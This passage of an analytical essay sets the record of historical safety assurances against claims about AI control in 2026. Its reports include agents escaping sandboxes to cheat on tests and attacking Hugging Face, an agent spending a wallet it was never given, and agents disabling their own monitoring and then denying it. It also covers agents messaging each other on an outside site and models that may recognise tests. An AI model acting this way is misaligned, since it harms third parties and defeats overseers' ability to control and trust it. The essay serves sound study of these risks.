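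In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to be exceptions to Perrow's theory, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets land within a minute or so of each other on a crowded, moving deck, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers found that crews trained constantly, checks overlapped, and even a very junior sailor could stop a landing. In an emergency, authority passed from the senior officers to whoever knew most about the problem. This answers Perrow's point about contradictory demands, because the crew could switch between the two styles of command.

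But the researchers had picked these organisations because they were reliable, and did not compare them with accident-prone ones. If organisations with the same habits had as many accidents as others, the habits would not explain the safety. Carrier crews can also practise and get feedback over thousands of landings, which is impossible for a disaster that has never happened.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons, which looked like a difficult case for Perrow because none had ever gone off by accident. But he found close calls in declassified files. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin,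 and pilots there headed for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving out and flashing his headlights.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better. Defenders of the Berkeley research can reply that someone caught the mistake, as one would expect in an organisation with many layers of checks. Near misses alone can't settle the dispute, but the organisation's response to them is more informative. Sagan found that officers often hid problems or blamed individuals. Files showing that they usually reported near misses promptly, and that similar ones then became rarer, would count against his conclusion. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion since 1945 is also evidence, but by the rule of three, 80 years without one only rule out a risk above about 4 percent a year.

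### What nobody could have tested, changed or planned for

The sociologist John Downer thinks some accidents have a simpler cause than the one Perrow described. Every design rests on assumptions about how the world behaves, and some are wrong even though engineers had good reasons to believe them. His example in *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011) is the Aloha Airlines jet that lost a large part of its roof over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had expected a crack in the skin to open a small flap and let the air out safely. Instead, many tiny cracks joined up. The tests had relied on the same understanding of metal fatigue as the design, so they could not easily have exposed the mistake.

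Downer infers that airliners are safe mainly because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from a huge number of flights. If so, a radically new design should be less safe at first, however thoroughly its makers test it. It would be evidence against him if such designs were regularly as safe as mature ones from their first year, or if inquiries kept finding that somebody had ignored a warning. His main example, the Aloha accident, is open to dispute because the official investigators blamed the airline's inspectors for missing cracks they could have found.

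David Collingridge described the problem with waiting for experience in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He therefore recommended choosing technologies that are cheap to correct over ones that merely look best on current forecasts. Leaded petrol fits his account well, but CFCs fit it less well, because rich countries stopped nearly all production within about eight years after DuPont agreed in 1988 to stop making them. His claim would be weaker if more late corrections were that quick, or if people had a good record of predicting harms early enough to act.

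Plans for a disaster nobody has experienced may have little basis. Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers, called some of them "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). His examples include plans for cleaning up huge oil spills and for protecting civilians in a nuclear war. The planners often borrowed from events they understood, such as by treating a huge spill as a larger version of a small one. The finished plans then served to persuade the public and regulators that someone was in control. Alyeska's preparations for a spill in Alaska fit this description.

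Clarke would be wrong about a particular plan if people had rehearsed it realistically, changed it when the rehearsal went badly, and then found that it worked. The London clearing house that handled Lehman's default in 2008 comes close because its members had rehearsed, but its planners could also draw on experience from earlier defaults by smaller members.

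## Assurances about AI control since 2023

Most of what AI developers and officials have said about control since 2023 is too broad to judge yet. A few claims were more specific, such as those about how often driverless cars injure people or whether a model in training can reach the internet, and results are already available for those.

### Waymo's crash record

In December 2023 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, published a comparison with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, against 2.78 for human drivers. That is 85 percent fewer, but the figure depended on very few crashes:

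7.1 × 0.41 ≈ 3

The claim has held up over a much longer distance. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo used its own judgment in choosing the comparable drivers, but its estimate of the human crash rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference.

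The record covers too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three over the same distance.

A good average can also hide a rare, dangerous mistake. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

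The assurance about injuries has held so far. Freeway driving needs a separate entry, marked undecided. Waymo's claim was unusually easy to check because minor crashes are common and the company expanded slowly enough for people to count them.

### OpenAI's sandboxes

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a claim that was about as narrow, but it held up less well. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several unreleased models could break into computer systems. The models worked as agents, taking many steps in a row without a person approving each one. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. Thousands of agents got out, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

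No one had told the agents to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat on their test problems by finding the answers elsewhere. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. It also had a warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed an agent with forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed.

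| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI gets an alert and traces the attack to its own agents |
| Late July | OpenAI pauses training for two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces stronger isolation and monitoring |
| 20 September | Another agent reaches the internet, and the automatic stop fails |
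| 25 September | OpenAI discloses this and pauses training again |

The assurance to assess is OpenAI's statement of 26 August that it had built its new network controls to ensure that a single compromise "does not, by itself, allow for unauthorized access to the internet". For the most severe alerts, OpenAI also expected staff to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

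On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got online anyway and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

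The assurance about isolation failed within 25 days. Most readers would have taken it to mean that one weakness would not be enough to break the isolation, but a single gap in OpenAI's network restrictions was. OpenAI could object that such a gap is different from the "single compromise" it had written about. If this alert counted as one of the most severe, staff also took five times as long as the new limit allowed.

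The monitoring did better. OpenAI had said in August that its current monitors, had they been running in July, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That was a weak test, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. September provided a fairer test, and the alert came within minutes. The attempt to stop the run failed, although a company can rehearse this as often as it likes by triggering a false alarm and checking whether the run ends.

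### The harm and the pause

OpenAI has reported no damage from the September agent. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend. OpenAI did not reply when Kahn asked about it.

The July attack was worse. Agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI said in August that these events had not affected its customers' data. Within a month it had disclosed other incidents, including some in which its agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. The August statement may well be true of the Hugging Face attack, but it would be false as a description of the whole summer.

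Other incidents involved government websites in the United States and Australia. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had reached no nonpublic information, and that the Department of Education said it had found no sign of any effect on its website or databases. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face attack the most severe event the company had seen. These intrusions affected real organisations, but they were far smaller in scale than the disasters people fear from AI.

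After the September failure, OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. This statement is more believable than the August one because it acknowledges that the next safeguards could fail too.

### Counting incidents

By 16 October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In one, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In its written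 reasoning, the agent considered whether it had permission, then treated the money as "effectively abandoned".

A month earlier, in mid-September, ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reported six disclosures. OpenAI was searching its old records and finding more incidents, so the rise to 19 does not mean that misbehaviour tripled in a month. Similarly, the newer review of laboratory infections counted far more cases than the older one. The total of 19 also does not measure everything the agents did. Kahn wrote in September that OpenAI had acknowledged "dozens" of incidents since July, so either one entry can cover several events or people are counting differently.

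Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar experience when it searched its records. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to somebody's real systems. It then found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

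Those four containment failures began with human error. The same outside partner built all four tests and mistakenly connected them to the open internet, while telling Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. This partly excuses the model, but it makes the containment look worse, because the instructions described a barrier that did not exist.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is harder to attribute to a setup error. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, deliberately allowing internet access and turning off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The figure is not an estimate for ordinary use, since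 the test covered one kind of task without the normal protections, but it is far too high to call this a freak event.

All of these totals depend on who looks for incidents and who publishes them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's publications about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't measure how often each company's models misbehave, since a company that published nothing would have no incidents on the list. METR also cautions that worse incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

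### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has also published long arguments that the risk from its models is acceptable. Engineers call this kind of document a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The risk they consider is misalignment, which here means a model acting in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted, with catastrophic results.

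The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the models in use in the summer of 2025 and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. By April it rated the risk as very low but higher than before, and it reported that a model had been willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low". On 1 September, when releasing a newer model, it explained that the increase reflected greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

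It is too early to tell whether these ratings were right. There has been no catastrophe, but a year without one would be unsurprising whether the risk was very low, low, or a good deal higher. Anthropic deserves some credit for raising its risk rating when the evidence changed, whereas DuPont did not revise its assurances about CFCs until 1988.

The outside reviews were useful but limited. METR (2026) agreed with the February rating but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. One of Anthropic's four cases involved an early version of that model in January. It happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's statement about public use. But nobody noticed the case until August, which shows that a lack of reported incidents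 is weak evidence when nobody has searched thoroughly.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August rating. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication, much like the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation's right to approve what the Bureau of Mines published about leaded petrol. METR, however, disclosed the arrangement and stated that Anthropic had removed nothing and that no conclusion had changed.

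### What the ratings are built from

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight main claims. Two of them are hard to check because they express likelihood in words rather than numbers. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting nearly everything a model does is "very unlikely". The other is that Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

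Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.5 percent and "somewhat likely" to mean 70 percent, while another takes them to mean 5 percent and 55 percent. The chance that such misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards is then

0.005 × 0.30 = 0.15%

for the first reader, and

0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25%

for the second. The percentages are invented, but both are fair readings of the English, and the second result is 15 times the first. Most people would accept "low" for a 0.15 percent chance of a minor accident. It is a strange word for a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe.

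The support for "very unlikely" also comes from combining four weaker arguments. Anthropic argues that hidden misalignment is unlikely given its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones, and somewhat unlikely given its experiments with deliberately harmful training and the way it trained the current models. Together, these arguments can provide strong support if they are independent. But a model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine at least two of them at once, the tests of the current models and the clean record of the earlier ones. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models' abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they get larger.

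The safeguards have had at least one long lapse that nobody noticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters and worsened an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result. The gap concerns misuse by people rather than misalignment, but both arguments assume that the safeguards are running.

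In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a simpler kind of safety case, based on models' abilities, which are easier to test than how models would choose to act. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, they tested whether models could get around oversight and work out what situation they were in. They argued that a model that fails such tests is almost certainly unable to do severe harm by secretly working against its developers. The models they tested showed no worrying level of either ability, but the argument stops applying once models improve enough to pass the tests. By August 2026, OpenAI was writing that its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless adequate safeguards stopped them.

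### Broad claims

The best-known statements about AI control lack some of the parts that would make them possible to score.

| Statement | Hazard | Means of control | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | superintelligent AI that people cannot steer | a dedicated research team | four years |
| Altman, 15 September 2026 | significant harm to people at large | the industry's ability | none |
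| Trump, 14 September 2026 | none | existing regulation and a "SMART PRESIDENT" | none |
| Vance, late September 2026 | AI seizing nuclear weapons, and killer robots | competition and product liability | none |

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. It promised the team working on this a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. It said that success was not guaranteed, so this was an aim rather than an assurance. In May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

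The four years end in July 2027, so the deadline has not yet passed, but it would be very surprising if OpenAI met it. In August 2026 the company was still working on how to get agents to stop safely when a task was impossible, which is a much easier problem than steering an AI far smarter than its makers.

Altman made the statement at a conference in San Francisco. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) quotes him as "very confident" that his company and the industry could do this safely. Five days later the agent got online and the automatic stop failed. This does not count as a failure of his assurance, because he was talking about significant harm to the public, and a few hours of unauthorised questions to a chatbot do not amount to that. But the timing shows that a company leader's confidence is a poor guide to whether a particular safeguard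 works.

Trump's remark is a slogan that no evidence could refute. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he also claimed the industry was already regulated. Later that month he agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

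Vance was more specific, saying that many Americans imagined machines taking over the country's nuclear weapons and robots killing people, as in the *Terminator* films, and that this was "just not gonna happen". It is too early to judge that assurance, and it was fairly safe to give, because if it failed badly enough nobody would be left to record the failure. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) also reports that he called the models' ability to help hackers "the most obvious negative use case" so far, and said the best protection was good cyber defence. He was describing people who use AI to break into systems. In the Hugging Face attack the agents chose the target themselves, so hacking and loss of control are less separate than he made them sound.

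### Developers who warn

In most of the older disputes, the makers of a technology reassured the public while outsiders warned of the dangers. By late 2026, several leading AI developers were giving warnings themselves, while the president and vice president played down the danger. Biologists had also warned about their own work, in 1974 and again over mirror bacteria, but they did not run companies that sold it.

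On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would prefer OpenAI never built superintelligence if building it required giving up human control of the future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. On the same day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A year earlier, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had written in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how to contain superintelligence.

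Some critics say these warnings are good for business. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's main AI laboratory, argued in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of human extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to win rules that would burden its smaller rivals. A warning also advertises the product, because a model that might escape human control must be very capable.

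OpenAI says shared rules are needed so that cautious companies do not fall behind, but such rules would also hold back its competitors. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. The pledge never to build superintelligence unsafely is a promise to act, like Kehoe's promise to withdraw leaded petrol at once if anyone proved it dangerous. Both depend on who decides whether the condition has been met.

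But the companies have at least as much reason to reassure people. They need customers to trust agents with their email and bank accounts, and a frightening incident can bring lawsuits or a ban. The warnings have also hurt the companies somewhat. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it had little choice after its safeguards failed twice. Anthropic's delay was more voluntary and perhaps less damaging to the company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

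Developers can also warn that the technology is dangerous while saying that their own company is the one careful enough to build it. Altman's confidence in September and his warning in November fit together in this way. The claim to be careful enough is an assurance and needs as much scrutiny as any other, however sincere the warning is.

The companies' motives matter less for the intrusions themselves, because outsiders can confirm much of what happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and the UK AI Security Institute published its own account of Claude Mythos 5. Disclosure has been slower when it depends on the developer. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had been leaving each other messages on an outside site.

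Incidents that happen entirely inside a company are even harder to check, because there is no outside victim to report them. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

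## What the record implies for a present claim about AI

The table lists 41 public assurances, from the *Titanic* to OpenAI's network controls. "Yes" in the second column means someone had already tested the claim itself in realistic conditions. "Partly" means the test left out something important or covered only something similar. The table omits judgments that were secret at the time, such as the Bravo fallout forecast (wrong) and the 1946 calculation that a bomb would not ignite the air (right).

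| Assurance | Tested when given? | Speaker's stake | Time to the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs are non-toxic and non-flammable (1930) | yes | inventor | years | held |
| Barriers will contain recombinant DNA (1976) | no | own research | about 3 years | held |
| Saccharin is safe for people (1977) | partly | industry | 3 to 23 years | held |
| Airliner software will not cause crashes | partly | makers, regulators | decades | held |
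| StarLink maize will not make people ill (1998) | no | maker | a few years | held |
| The clearing house will honour its swaps (2008) | yes | clearing house | 3 weeks | held |
| The LHC will not destroy the Earth | partly | own research | years | held |
| Waymo's cars injure fewer people (2023) | yes | maker | under 3 years | held so far |
| Reactor cores melt once in 20,000 years (1975) | partly | indirect | decades | partly held |
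| Refuges will keep Bt crops working (1990s) | no | crop developers | from 5 years | partly held |
| Losses will rarely exceed value at risk (from 1998) | partly | banks | 10 years | partly held |
| AAA mortgage securities are safe (2000s) | partly | fees | under 10 years | partly held |
| The *Titanic* is practically unsinkable (1911) | no | trade journal | about a year | failed |
| Leaded petrol is safe for the public (1924) | partly | inventor | about 50 years | failed |
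| Bravo's evacuees will not fall ill (1954) | partly | ran the tests | years | failed |
| CFCs do not threaten the ozone layer (1974–88) | no | maker | 14 years | failed |
| One Shuttle flight in 100,000 will fail (before 1986) | no | managers | 25 flights | failed |
| Portfolio insurance guarantees a floor (1985) | partly | inventor | 2 years | failed |
| The Therac-25 is 100,000 times safer (1985) | partly | maker | 3 months | failed |
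| Only two laboratories hold smallpox (mid-1980s) | no | small | about 30 years | failed |
| The sheep ban will last three weeks (1986) | partly | ministry | 3 weeks | failed |
| C8 has no known ill effects (1991) | partly | maker | 21 years | failed |
| Weeds are unlikely to resist glyphosate (1997) | partly | maker | first case a year earlier | failed |
| StarLink will stay out of food (1998) | none known | maker | 2 years | failed |
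| Trial rice will stay out of the food supply (by 2001) | none known | owner | 5 years | failed |
| Bentgrass will stay in its zone (2003) | partly | makers | about a year | failed |
| AAA-rated CDOs are safe (2000s) | partly | fees | a few years | failed |
| Derivatives make big banks more resilient (2005) | partly | official | 3 years | failed |
| The credit downturn will not be systemic (2006) | no | official | 18 months | failed |
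| Subprime trouble is likely to be contained (2007) | no | official | months | failed |
| Secret software flaws will stay in US hands (2014) | no | government | 3 years | failed |
| Horizon did not lose branches' money (2015) | no | owner | 4 years | failed |
| The 737 MAX is as safe as any airliner (2018) | partly | maker | 3 months | failed |
| TerraUSD will stay at one dollar (2020) | no | issuer | 2 years | failed |
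| One compromise will not let agents online (2026) | not known | developer | 25 days | failed |
| DuPont's lead factories are now safe (1925) | partly | maker | records missing | undecided |
| New reactors will almost never melt down | no | makers, operators | pending | undecided |
| Waymo's cars are safe on freeways | partly | maker | pending | undecided |
| Risk from Anthropic's models is low (2025–26) | partly | developer | pending | undecided |
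| The industry can build AI safely (Altman, 2026) | no | developer | pending | undecided |
| AI will not seize nuclear weapons (Vance, 2026) | no | official | pending | undecided |

Of the 35 assurances whose outcome is known, 23 failed, 4 partly held and 8 held. All three that were backed by a realistic test held. In each of those cases the organisation giving the assurance ran the test itself, so whether a test is realistic may matter more than whether it is independent. But three cases are very few, and it is easy to call a test realistic once you know that the claim held.

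The stake column is of limited use for judging an assurance, because nearly everyone who gave one had something to gain, including most of those who turned out to be right.

### Why 66 percent is not a base rate

These cases are not a random sample of expert assurances. Most are famous, usually because something went wrong, and four of the failures come from one financial crisis.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that only 2 percent of assurances fail, but that a failed one is 100 times as likely to get into the history books. The share of failures in the history books is then

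(0.02 × 100) / (0.02 × 100 + 0.98) ≈ 67%

which is almost exactly what the table shows. A true failure rate of 20 percent would give the same result if failures were only eight times as likely to become known. The table therefore fits both the 2 percent or so of new drugs that regulators or makers later withdraw for safety and the fifth, at most, of checkable British planning predictions that proved falsely reassuring. It is much better evidence of how assurances fail than of how often they do.

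### Discounting what insiders say

The usual reason for distrusting insiders is that they might lie, but there is a better one that applies to honest people too. An assurance is evidence of safety only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had the product been dangerous. Suppose that 95 percent of companies with a safe product call it safe, and so do 80 percent of companies with a dangerous one. If one product in ten is dangerous, the chance that a product is dangerous after its maker has called it safe is

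(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

so the assurance has reduced the risk from 10 percent to 8.6 percent, which is hardly worth having.

The history suggests the real figures may be about this bad. Boeing, the Post Office and DuPont all sounded confident while their own files contained evidence against their claims. Greenspan also sounded confident but apparently meant what he said, and an outsider could not have told these cases apart by listening.

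Confidence can also grow for bad reasons. The programmer Simon Willison relays a security researcher's warning that AI companies are repeating a mistake partly blamed for the *Challenger* disaster. They let unreliable model output trigger real actions, usually without harm, and gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time". Companies may also lose the people whose job is to object. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. Bilge writes for ControlAI, a campaign group, so he has his own stake in the debate.

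Still, a listener who gives a company's assurance no weight should go back to what they thought before hearing it, rather than believe the opposite. For most new products, that earlier view should be fairly reassuring. Anyone who decided in 1977 that saccharin must be dangerous because its makers called it safe was wrong.

### Expecting institutions to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to learn to control AI much as they learned to control earlier technologies. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that this would not take technical breakthroughs or drastic new policies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they did not mean unimportant.

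Much of their case depends on how organisations adopt risky tools. They argue that an AI system has to work reliably on minor jobs before anyone gives it major ones, so most dangerous faults should show up while they can do little harm. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

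They also point out many options between trusting a model completely and having a person approve every step. Operators can audit a system, monitor it while it runs, limit its access to what the task requires, and install automatic cut-offs. They treat deception by a model as an important engineering problem, and note that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

Competition could undermine all this, but they answer that companies have often raced to cut corners, as in steamboats, meatpacking, mining and early aviation, and that these races ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of their accidents. Among makers of driverless cars, cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its driverless unit. They concede that social media has gone much worse, partly because harm is hard to trace to a particular product. Past false alarms also support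 their case, since about two in five of the famous health warnings that Mazur studied did not prove valid.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed their minds on some points. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to what could go wrong before a model's release. But they think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also see the recent incidents as support for their view that trouble appears early, because the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks.

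In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions are an important source of stability but "need serious reforms". They call society's ability to absorb harm the most neglected defence and want it to become central. Narayanan was more relaxed in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, where he answered the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

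Institutions mostly adapted after the harm, which weakens this view. The US government did not propose health limits on lead in petrol until about fifty years after the first warnings, and people could correct that mistake only because they had survived it. A safeguard that relies on gradual adoption also cannot prevent harm that happens before adoption begins. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before anyone had given them even a minor job.

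Other critics object to the comparison with earlier technologies. *ai is not normal technology* argues that AI could spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it. Among other things, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that controls are enough when a model's aims are wrong.

### Why AI may not fit the record

A faulty valve leaks whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. If it does, even a thousand clean tests may not show how it behaves when it isn't being tested.

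Some of the older safeguards faced something that could adapt to them. Weeds and insects evolved, other traders worked out what the portfolio insurers would have to sell, and hackers used the leaked Windows flaw. Including the bacteria of 1976 and OpenAI's agents, the table has six such cases. Four of those assurances failed, one partly held and one held. This is a worse record than the rest of the table, but six hand-picked cases can't establish a rate. The comparison with AI is also limited because weeds don't plan.

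It is also unclear how much today's AI agents plan to get around their controls. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) placed three incidents at Level 2 of the think tank's scale for loss of control. In each, a model had broken through its intended limits and acted on real systems without specific permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to cheat on a test. That is much less alarming than a long-term plan to escape, but it means controls now have to stop agents that look for gaps in them.

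Aircraft makers also change their designs slowly and learn from millions of flights, whereas AI developers may replace a model within months, before anyone has learned much about it. People inspect nuclear reactors, but AI developers also use AI to check AI, as when Anthropic had Claude review records of Claude's own behaviour.

Even someone who thinks history applies to AI has to choose which cases to compare it with. Vermeer's RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He picked these four mainly because influential people were already drawing on them. Altman had proposed an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy, Mozilla had called for openness, and others wanted a pause like the one in genetic engineering. Vermeer finds no perfect match, but he thinks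 the nuclear model might suit AI that is very dangerous and needs a lot of expensive equipment, and that the internet's looser rules might suit AI that poses little risk.

The history of nuclear weapons supports opposite lessons, because it includes both a mistaken reassurance and a warning that proved much too gloomy. After 1945 some American policymakers believed that their country could keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In the 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. By Vermeer's count only ten ever have, and South Africa gave its weapons up. For accidents involving civilian AI, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather compare AI with nuclear power than with nuclear weapons, which may be reasonable but also suits their argument.

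In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) describes President Trump urging the United Nations to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and argues that such terms distort policy. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) warn against using past successes to predict that AI will turn out fine. They are right, but past disasters are no better a basis for predicting how AI will turn out.

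The behaviour of organisations does carry over from earlier technologies to AI. OpenAI's managers missed the significance of a warning in May, and the automatic stop did not work when it was needed in September. Neither failure depended on how AI works, and the engineers who investigated the Therac-25 would have recognised both.

### Is full control impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that no assurance about very advanced AI could be true. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a driverless car to stop:

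- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good.

He argues that none of these can guarantee both safety and control. Explicit control fails if someone orders the machine to "Disobey!", because it disobeys whether or not it follows the order. Delegated control leaves the machine in charge. Implicit and aligned control only trade some safety for some control. He also draws on impossibility results from other fields, including a theorem that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must contain a model of it. He doubts that people could model a mind far beyond their own.

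The paradox proves less than it seems to. A soldier cannot obey the order "Disobey!" either, but armies still function. A machine that responded to nonsensical orders by asking what the person meant would be under control in every way that matters. The theorem about regulators concerns perfect regulation. Less than perfect regulation can still be useful, as when a fuse protects a house without a model of every appliance in it.

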